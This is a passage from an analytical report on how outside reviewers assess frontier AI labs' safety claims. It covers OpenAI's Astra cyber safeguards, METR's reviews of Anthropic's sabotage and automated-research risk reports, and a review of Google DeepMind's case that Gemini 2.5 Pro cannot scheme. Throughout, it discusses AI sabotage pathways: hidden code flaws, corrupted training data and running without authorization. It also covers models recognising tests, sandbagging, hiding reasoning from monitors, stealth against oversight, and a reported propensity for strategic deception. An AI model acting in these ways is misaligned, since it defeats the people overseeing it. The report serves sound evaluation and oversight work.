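The only published rating that changed was for cybersecurity capability, which rose from High for GPT-5.6 Sol to Critical for Astra. That rating determines which protections OpenAI adds. When OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, later in September, it rated them High and used the same safeguards as for the GPT-5.6 generation.

OpenAI's view of the residual risk also changed. On 7 August it would not release Astra, and 25 days later it found the safeguards sufficient. The advisory group made a recommendation and the leadership decided, using an internal Safeguards Report that the system card summarises. OpenAI had a fair reason to withhold details that could help attackers, but it also published no figure for the residual risk, no level of risk it would accept and no account of any disagreement within the advisory group.

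The 2023 rule might have been easy for Astra to satisfy, although it looks stricter because the model's score would have had to fall from critical to medium before release. With its default safeguards on, Astra completed only 2.4% of the proof-of-concept exploit tasks, and a post-mitigation score based on tests like that one could well have been medium or low. The current approach is based on how the safeguards hold up under attack, which is a better standard, but it gives outsiders less to check the result against.

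Outsiders can verify parts of the case. AISI's result supports the capability rating, and the makers of the affected software can examine the flaws that OpenAI reported to them. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak the product. The misconduct monitor is much harder to check, because customers see only summaries of Astra's reasoning, and AISI found that up to 80% of those summaries were missing in long simulated cyber runs.

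Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledges the restrictions will also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their own systems. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, argued that the same abilities would make attackers more effective without appropriate safeguards. If OpenAI is too cautious, defenders lose a tool while attackers may find another model. Without a published estimate of the residual risk, neither the benefits nor the harms of the restrictions are easy to assess.

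Since the release, OpenAI has made safety cases a long-term goal for its training runs, though it concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes protections for each stage of a model's life: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release. The company has also agreed to let outside assessors work on its premises, where they could see evidence that the system card leaves out.

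## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal Safeguards Report. Anthropic's risk reports give a fuller account of the dangers its models pose, the controls around them and the reasons for its ratings. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports since October 2025. It has generally accepted Anthropic's view that the risk was low but has repeatedly found weaknesses in the evidence.

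### The reports and their ratings

Anthropic wrote its first report as practice for duties it might later impose on itself. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covers the models the company had deployed by the summer of 2025. It assesses the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, might contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and rates that risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

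At that time, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, required an argument of this kind only for models that crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic explained that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that the judgements involved were more subjective than it would like. It had therefore committed to write a sabotage report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, even if the model did not seem to cross the threshold. It makes sense to assess the residual risk anyway when a capability rating is this uncertain.

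A rewrite of the policy later that month introduced general risk reports covering all of Anthropic's deployed models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, requires each report to explain how the models' capabilities, the threats and the controls fit together, and to assess the overall level of risk. Each report must also give Anthropic's reasoning on whether the models' benefits justify the risks. An earlier version of the policy had committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. A rating of "low" is therefore no longer enough to determine whether a model should be released, since Anthropic also weighs the benefits.

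Ratings in words also make agreement look more exact than it is. In its review of the pilot, METR called the sabotage risk "low" in one summary and "very low" in another. Two readers can both endorse "very low" even if one takes it to mean a 1 in 100 chance and the other a 1 in 10,000 chance.

### When outside review is required

Anthropic says it aims to have credible, independent outsiders review its risk reports, but its policy requires this only in special cases. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the February version required an outside review only if a model was "highly capable" (a very high bar) and Anthropic judged that it had "significantly redacted" the report. METR's early reviews therefore seem to have gone beyond the policy's requirements.

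Anthropic decides whether each condition holds. Similarly, Canadian departments' own answers to a questionnaire can determine whether their system needs a peer review. Anthropic partly addressed this problem in April 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, may now request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. The blogger Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used its power to request a review when the August 2026 report appeared.

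### How METR graded the pilot

METR received a draft of the pilot report on 20 August 2025 and published its review ten weeks later. The draft traced nine pathways by which a model's sabotage could set up a later catastrophe:

- sabotage of safety research, either broadly or at chosen points (two pathways)
- hidden flaws in code, or corrupted training data, that affect future models (two)
- leaks that harm the developer (one)
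- a model running outside the company, or inside it without authorization (two)
- sabotage within other AI developers or major governments (two)

For each pathway, Anthropic named the factors that reduced the risk and estimated their strength. It also made three general claims about Claude Opus 4: the model was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or evidence of its actions on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations. The first two claims depend on what the model could not do, so they become harder to defend as models become more capable.

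METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades the report's main claims on three separate dimensions. Analytical rigour concerns whether the reasoning supports the claim with the right degree of confidence. Adequacy of information concerns whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left ambiguities it could easily have resolved by sharing more. Agreement is METR's own opinion of the claim, based on any evidence it has, including from other sources.

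| Claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from Opus 4 is very low | Non-critical issues | Non-critical issues | Agree |
| Each of the nine pathways adds little risk | Sufficient for all nine | Sufficient for seven, non-critical issues for two | Agree |
| Unreliable at complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical issues | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
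| Unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Non-critical issues | Sufficient | Mostly agree |

METR also labelled each objection by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but, in METR's judgement, does not overturn the conclusion. A critical issue is likely to affect the conclusion itself.

The published review lists nine minor issues. In one, METR objected that Anthropic had treated Opus 4's vulnerability to jailbreaks as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans, although the two are largely unrelated. Another concerned trials in which auditors looked for flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The auditors found them, but the flaws were broad and easy to trigger, so METR learned little about whether the auditors would find a subtle one.

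Two of the three significant issues concerned the evidence about Opus 4's motives. METR thought that Anthropic relied too heavily on the absence of warning signs in the model's written reasoning, and that it was too confident in ruling out the possibility that Opus 4 had recognised its alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and behaved better in them. METR still considered serious hidden misconduct unlikely, mainly because of Opus 4's limited abilities and METR's experience with earlier models.

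The third was about how Anthropic judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or corrupting training data, which it had not explained. METR pointed out that the difficulty probably depends on the company's precautions, and that a current model might conceivably manage either without them. Readers therefore could not tell how much of the low rating came from the model's weakness and how much from the precautions, which someone could remove or fail to maintain.

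An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 and 3, some of them new. Many of the original issues were gone because Anthropic had revised its report to fix them. The revisions were useful, but they meant that readers saw little of what had been wrong with the original argument. In 2026 METR began publishing two versions of some reviews, one of the report as first received and one that accounts for Anthropic's changes. It advises readers to rely on the review of the original report.

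### Answers taken on trust

For the pilot, METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, and samples of data from earlier alignment tests. It also saw the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. Anthropic's staff answered further questions in writing and in interviews.

METR could check Anthropic's redactions because it had both the redacted and unredacted versions of the report. It found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable. The only ones that mattered to its conclusions concerned the computing power behind Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a short description of what it had removed.

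METR also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions that its assessment relied on. The company was to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. They included the following:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability.
- The company knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning might look misleadingly innocent.
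- Nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests during its training.
- Anthropic had told METR everything its researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be.

The checklist is public, but Anthropic's answers are not. METR asked Anthropic to show the answers to Anthropic employees. This would make a false answer riskier, since any employee might recognise it and object. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers and compare their accounts. Anthropic invited volunteers and allowed METR to contact other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview is a weak check on a whole company.

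Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can make the chain of thought a less faithful record of the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

Anthropic's first answer was mistaken, and METR found out only because it asked a more specific question, though Anthropic's willingness to correct the record is evidence of good faith. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the growth in computing power between models. When METR asked whether employees had reported any concerns, Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of violations of its policy related to sabotage, and METR had to accept that answer too.

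*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) recounts a later episode in which Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests, that it had not noticed for eleven months. Anthropic raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons as a result. METR's reviews did not cover that risk. If an outsider had asked during those months whether the filters were fully in place, an honest employee would probably have said yes. A reviewer needs logs, or tests of the running system, to find a failure that the company doesn't know about. Bank validators are supposed to make this kind of check.

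METR also depended on Anthropic for permission to publish. In the pilot, Anthropic reviewed the text for confidential material and changed nothing. For the reviews of May and October 2026, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication but did not use it. Throughout the May review, METR was free to tell people that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders could at least have noticed if no review appeared. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove sensitive details but not block a review.

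### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought several supporting claims were weak without further analysis and experiments. Its main doubt was again whether the alignment tests were sensitive enough, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. METR also knew of some low-severity misconduct that the tests had missed, which suggested that they might have missed more.

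METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. This evidence is relevant and comes from far more varied use than any test, but Anthropic did not have it when it decided to release the model. A few weeks without major incidents is also only weak evidence against a rare catastrophe or unnoticed sabotage inside Anthropic.

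Two months later, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was more critical. It examined the claim that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Such automation could advance weapons, or AI itself, faster than governments and companies can respond. METR agreed with the rating but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it.

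Anthropic had few good tests left, because its models were already scoring near the top of most of them. It relied instead on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. METR found several flaws in the survey:

- **The answers were too coarse.** The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have picked the same answer as one who thought it was 1%.
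- **The follow-up went in one direction.** Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify what they meant, and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.
- **The wording pointed to an answer.** The title and opening line told employees that the survey would help to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level. The label above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.
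- **People judge these things badly.** METR's earlier randomised trials had made it sceptical that people can accurately assess how AI affects their own work.
- **The sample was small.** Even if 15 employees chosen at random all gave the lowest answer, the rule of three would leave room for about a fifth of their colleagues to disagree.

METR saw only summaries of the follow-up messages, and nothing in them led it to expect that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Selective follow-up can distort a result even without pressure. Nobody contacted the other 11 employees to check whether any of them had also misunderstood the question and would have given a higher answer after a conversation, so corrections could only lower the apparent risk.

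Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one gave no clear answer. METR dropped this objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

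METR raised two further objections that would have applied even to a perfect survey. First, Anthropic had argued only that the model could not fully automate research, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Second, Anthropic had used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, assuming that AI would automate AI research first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted to see an argument for it.

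Because of these gaps, METR marked itself "uncertain" about whether the model's inability to fully automate research was enough to call the risk low. It accepted the overall rating mainly because of evidence from outside the report. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had largely automated any dangerous field of science. METR also agreed that the risk would be very low if every AI developer had similar models and practices, so the rating did not depend on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals.

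### A sound rating with unsound evidence

In May, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found that Anthropic's own tests and arguments did not justify that rating on their own. A reviewer can use any relevant information to judge whether the risk is very low, but has to set aside outside information when judging whether the developer's evidence supports the rating.

One way to judge evidence is to ask whether it would have looked different if the risk had been higher. If the 15 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic could have reported the same survey result. The survey might have detected a model that most respondents considered a likely replacement, but it could not distinguish a small chance from a substantial one.

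This matters most for the next model. People can accept the current rating if its conclusion is right, but they can trust the developer's next rating only if the method behind it works. A method that gives reassuring results at both 1% and 40% may keep giving them as the danger grows. The outside evidence that justified the rating of Opus 4.6 took months of public use to accumulate. Such evidence will not always be available in time, and a model that Anthropic uses only internally has no public record.

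METR would have been wrong to ignore what it knew and reject a conclusion it believed. Its separate grades let readers see both judgements. But the severity labels partly hide the difference, since an issue counts as critical only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the conclusion. The May review has no critical issues, but METR says that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have marked some issues as critical if the answers had not reassured it. Someone who looked only for critical issues would conclude that the evidence was stronger than METR thought.

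METR recommended using neutral wording, surveying a larger sample, and either adding an option for chances below 1% or letting employees give any percentage. It also suggested tracking indicators such as research spending and algorithmic efficiency, which might show faster progress before finished models do.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second general risk report, 186 pages long, on 14 August 2026. It covered models that existed on 15 July, including unreleased ones. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", but acknowledged that the evidence could plausibly still support "very low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", although ai.rud.is found Anthropic noticeably less sure of that rating.

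Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims in its case on misalignment, many with a probability expressed in words. One is that severe misalignment that is unknown to Anthropic and affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the particular way Anthropic trained these models, and its alignment tests. On their own, two of the arguments support only a rating of "unlikely", and the other two only "somewhat unlikely".

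Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one only if they would not all fail for the same reason. For example, if a model could recognise tests and behave well in them, both the alignment tests and the good record of earlier models might be misleading. A reviewer would need to know how far Anthropic had allowed for this before accepting "very unlikely".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the interviews and supporting material that METR had used for the pilot. Reviewers who have only a developer's report can test its logic and look for contradictions, but they have to take its facts as given. Anthropic made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none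 of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

METR had much more information for its review of the section on automated research. The review was part of a larger investigation, for which Anthropic supplied extensive internal data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

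### The early-warning threshold

Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.
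- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the yearly gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity is a lower threshold, since twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

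In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still below a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

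Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's illustration, that would mean a gain of about 76-fold in a year instead of 81-fold, a difference far too small to measure reliably. METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. METR could identify the omission only because it had read both versions.

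METR did not conclude that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold by July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' findings in November and said that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have "already been crossed" (quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz, 2026). Her comment came nearly four months after the date METR's review covered, so the two judgements do not necessarily conflict.

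METR was also consistent in judging the risk low even if the models had crossed the threshold. The threshold is a warning about the pace of AI progress, while "low" describes the chance of a catastrophe from the models that existed in July. A company can cross the threshold well before the risk of catastrophe changes.

Anthropic changed its position within days. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the change appeared in its prospectus.

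| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk report, public version | Acceleration is below a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | First amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR's review | The July models had plausibly crossed it |
| 9 November | Safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
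| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met it |

In the final document, Anthropic said it had based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It could therefore say on 9 November that its newest released model had not met the threshold and the next day that the company had. Zinner considers the two statements compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the expected course of Anthropic's research.

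Anthropic did not mention METR in its reasons for the change, although the dates might suggest that METR's review prompted it. Three days before the review came out, the company had also warned that it might soon meet the threshold. It may have known METR's opinion by then, because it had the right to redact the review before publication, but that would not show that METR persuaded Anthropic to make the change.

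A threshold that depended only on observation could be triggered too late to serve as a warning, which is a good reason to let expectations count. Anthropic admitted in the filing that much of the evidence on the pace of AI research lags behind the research itself. By the time better test scores confirm an acceleration, the research behind them is months old. In the 2 November amendment, the company also acknowledged that it had once recognised a significant acceleration only after it happened.

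But outsiders find a forecast harder to check than a measurement. In the filing, Anthropic did not identify the future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration it expects. Anthropic also removed material, including forecasts for future models, from a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's incentives don't show whether the forecast is reliable, because they conflict. Meeting the threshold brings extra work and scrutiny, which discourages the company from announcing it lightly. But a company selling shares may also want investors to hear that its research is speeding up, and it has legal reasons to disclose a risk early.

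When Anthropic meets the threshold, the policy does not require it to stop developing models. The company plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests and stronger internal red-teaming. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

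At this threshold, Anthropic plans for its risk reports to describe progress on these measures and for at least one external party that is "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested" to review the reports. Anthropic said on 10 November that it was still assessing the underlying data and the implications of meeting the threshold, and that further reports would follow. A reviewer of those reports will need the forecasts behind the new classification to judge whether it is justified.

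## An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

Anthropic gave METR unpublished material for its reviews. In April 2026, another group of outside researchers reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case using almost entirely public documents. They found that the company's evidence supported much narrower claims than the one it had made.

### Google DeepMind's five steps

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company handles the most serious risks of its models. Version 3.1, released on 17 April, has five steps: identifying risks, assessing inherent risk, applying safeguards, assessing residual risk and deciding whether to accept it.

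Google DeepMind assesses inherent risk by testing whether a model has reached certain capability thresholds. A model at a "critical capability level" could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. If a model is below all of these levels, the company treats its risk as acceptable. Otherwise, the company adds safeguards, tests them and assesses the remaining risk.

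| Level the model has reached | Residual risk assessment | Safety case | Uses covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not required | Not required | None |
| Tracked: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Required | Not required | Release outside Google |
| Critical: those weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Required | Required | Release outside Google |
| Tracked: stealth and situational awareness | Required | Not required | Outside release and high-risk internal use |
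| Critical: speeding up or automating AI research | Required | Required | Outside release and high-risk internal use |

An "appropriate governance function" then decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. It can consider how well the safeguards work, how often people have misused similar models, and what rival models offer. A release may seem to add little risk if another company's model is just as capable and less well protected. The scope of the release matters too, since a small private release may pose much less risk than a public one. In September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

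A GovAI researcher welcomes the tracked levels in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but finds the governance section thin. The company does not say who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree. Outside experts may take part "as needed", but there is no rule about when they are needed or what they would see.

### The claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the safety case in May 2025, in a paper on tests for two abilities. The safety case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The company claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by scheming. This argument avoids the harder task of proving that the model has no such aims.

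The two abilities are stealth, meaning the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness, meaning the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both basic situational awareness and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

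If both premises are true, the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. Google DeepMind supports the first partly by comparing the model to employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. It supports the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

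The Gemini safety case is an inability case, an argument about what the model cannot do, so it belongs to the framework's inherent-risk step. At critical levels, the framework requires control cases, which rely on safeguards. The reviewers thought the Gemini case mixed the two types, because its argument also depended on how well people oversee the model.

### The review team and its method

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes a review by six people, who each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

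The team used Assurance 2.0, a method for examining safety arguments. Robin Bloomfield, a co-author of the review, developed it with John Rushby. Reviewers look for doubts about the claims, evidence and reasoning, with the aim of leaving no credible doubt that could change the conclusion.

In this method, a defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step in the reasoning. For example, Google DeepMind claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on the stealth tests. One defeater is that the company tested very few people and their results were noisy, so the human score is uncertain. The company could remove this defeater by testing more people. Otherwise, it should assess the risk that the doubt creates and explain why it accepts that risk.

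The review lists 20 defeaters, 10 of which Google DeepMind had already identified. The company acknowledged that they were important but expected the case to hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues objected that the company had neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable.

### Scope and system

The reviewers first read the case separately, to avoid influencing one another, then tried to establish exactly what it covered. They could not find a definition of "severe harm". In another paper, Google DeepMind describes severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. The reviewers set their own threshold, counting a single incident as severe if it caused losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

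This complaint is fair, because nobody can check whether a model is incapable of severe harm unless the amount is specified. But the reviewers' threshold is far below OpenAI's, which is hundreds of billions of dollars for economic damage. A model could therefore be capable of severe harm by the reviewers' definition but not by OpenAI's.

The main claim was also broader than the argument for it. In the diagram of the case, Google DeepMind states that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The text mostly discusses harm through scheming, and the abstract says only that the model is "almost certainly incapable" of such harm. The reviewers understood that the company chose the broad wording deliberately because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the claim depends even more on the quality of that oversight, which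 the paper does not describe in practical terms.

Google DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment" without specifying who would use the model or for what. The term might mean use within Google DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services used by billions of people.

To see what the tests had left out, the reviewers modeled a typical internal system with eleven components, including the people who assign and review tasks, the software that gives the language model information and tools, and the monitors and logs. Google DeepMind's tests mainly examine one component, the language model. This matters for situational awareness because a system with memory and access to documents may contain details that the model would not have discovered on its own.

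### Whether the case informed a release

The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it only as research. The company cited the case in the model's published documentation, but later described its whole approach to misalignment as exploratory.

The answer affects how much of the criticism is fair. Barrett and colleagues judged the safety case by the standards they would expect for a release decision. They looked for a log of hazards, numerical risk targets and an estimate of residual risk, as they would in aviation or the car industry. A research paper that introduces new tests would not normally include these.

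Google DeepMind's later *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) suggests that the argument has had some practical influence. The report repeats the argument and gives new results, in which Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. The company says it has no explicit criteria for accepting risk on the basis of these tests. But when outside testers found that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", the company used the results to interpret that finding. It accepted that the deception might affect users, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness.

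The inability argument therefore influenced how seriously Google DeepMind took an outside warning. If the argument is weak, the warning deserves more weight than the company gave it.

### Paths to harm and two software failures

The reviewers next traced their own paths from internal use of a model to severe harm and found some that did not require both abilities. For example, an unreliable model could cause severe harm through a mistake. Such paths count against the broad claim in the diagram, but not against the narrower claim about scheming.

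They also used these paths to decide how rigorous the case needed to be. As in the car industry, they considered how severe the harm could be, how exposed people would be to it and how easily someone could control it. They rated severity as high, thought exposure could be high if Google used the model widely, and found controllability uncertain. They concluded that the case needed very strong evidence.

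The comparison with employees came under the most direct attack. Google DeepMind states as a premise that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". It says this rests on threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short argument by analogy. They offered two counterexamples:

- **CrowdStrike, 2024.** The security company sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The estimated losses were at least $2 billion in the UK alone.
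- **Knight Capital, 2012.** The trading firm installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

In both cases, people working under ordinary oversight did great damage with a single change and no unusual skill at concealment. The CrowdStrike case clearly refutes the premise as written if severe harm starts at $1 billion, the reviewers' threshold. The Knight Capital case does not, because the loss was less than half that amount.

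Both failures were also accidents, whereas the safety case concerns deliberate, covert harm. Google DeepMind could fix the premise by limiting it to people who intend harm. The accidents would still show that ordinary checks can miss a very damaging change, which makes it less plausible that only the most skilled people could get one past those checks. They would not show how often deliberate attempts succeed.

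The reviewers mention a more relevant example in an appendix. The French bank Société Générale announced a loss of about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader deliberately hid unauthorised positions. That is well above the reviewers' threshold but far below OpenAI's. The premise may therefore hold for harm on the largest scale but fail for harm of a few billion dollars, which is another reason to define the term.

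### Checking the logic

Two reviewers each examined one branch of the argument and then criticised the other's work. They objected to the second premise because it requires only that the model lack "at least one" of two abilities, stealth and situational awareness. The reasoning is valid if a model needs both to cause severe harm, but it leaves no protection if that turns out to be wrong. If stealth alone were enough, a model with stealth but no situational awareness would satisfy the premise and could still cause severe harm.

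The reviewers recommended showing that the model lacks both abilities. The conclusion could then hold even if the first premise contained some errors. This seems a sensible improvement, and Google DeepMind already tests for both.

The reviewers also checked the sources the company cited as evidence of an expert consensus on situational awareness. The sources supported the view that this ability matters for safety and comes in degrees, but they did not establish that "basic" awareness was the right minimum for severe harm. One also discussed alignment failures that require no awareness.

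### How much the tests show

Two reviewers weighed the test results using confirmation theory, which compares how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without situational awareness always fails a test, and a model with it fails half the time. Each independent failure then doubles the odds that the model lacks the ability, so eleven would multiply them by 2^11, or about 2,000. But the reviewers found that nine of the eleven tests checked much the same thing: whether the model notices that it has to change a settings file to finish its task. They counted only about three distinct tests, and three failures multiply the odds by eight. Starting from even odds, the chance that the model has the ability would be 11% after three independent failures, compared with 0.05% after eleven.

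Barrett and colleagues used verbal ratings instead of publishing figures like these, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. For both abilities, they found "moderate" support for the claim that the model does not reliably show the ability in Google DeepMind's tests, and "weak" support for the claim that it lacks the ability in real use. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the company's claim, and two others were weak evidence against it.

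This was the only technique whose results the reviewers did not find directly useful. The two people who tried it still valued having to look at the evidence from several angles, and they recommended it if time permits.

### Three counter-cases

Finally, the team wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. They are not arguments that severe harm will happen.

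The tests cannot support the conclusion. A model might deliberately underperform on them, and a model that could do this would already have some of the awareness they are meant to detect. Google DeepMind acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers found no attempt to rule it out. They also argued that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which behavioural tests alone cannot demonstrate. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about three billion trials without a failure.

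The point about one in a billion is correct, but it would defeat any current safety case for an advanced AI model that relied on behavioural tests. It is more useful as an argument for adding other kinds of evidence, such as studies of a model's internal workings, than as a criticism of this case. The reviewers say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to Google DeepMind.

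In the paper, Google DeepMind does not say who reviews the model's work, who can stop the model or how quickly. The reviewers also doubted that much can be inferred about AI systems from the record of human employees, since AI systems can work faster and produce more than people can realistically check. Google DeepMind had raised several of these doubts itself but had not resolved them.

Testing the product is not enough, because developers update models often and a result for one version may not apply to the next. In other safety-critical industries, companies also have to show that they control changes, protect the integrity of their tests, employ competent staff and give someone the authority to stop a release.

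Google DeepMind expected its case to cover immediate successors to the model for about four months. The reviewers considered this limit too informal because the company was working to improve some of the abilities that would invalidate the case. These include planning and awareness of context, which make a model more useful but also more dangerous.

### Google DeepMind's position

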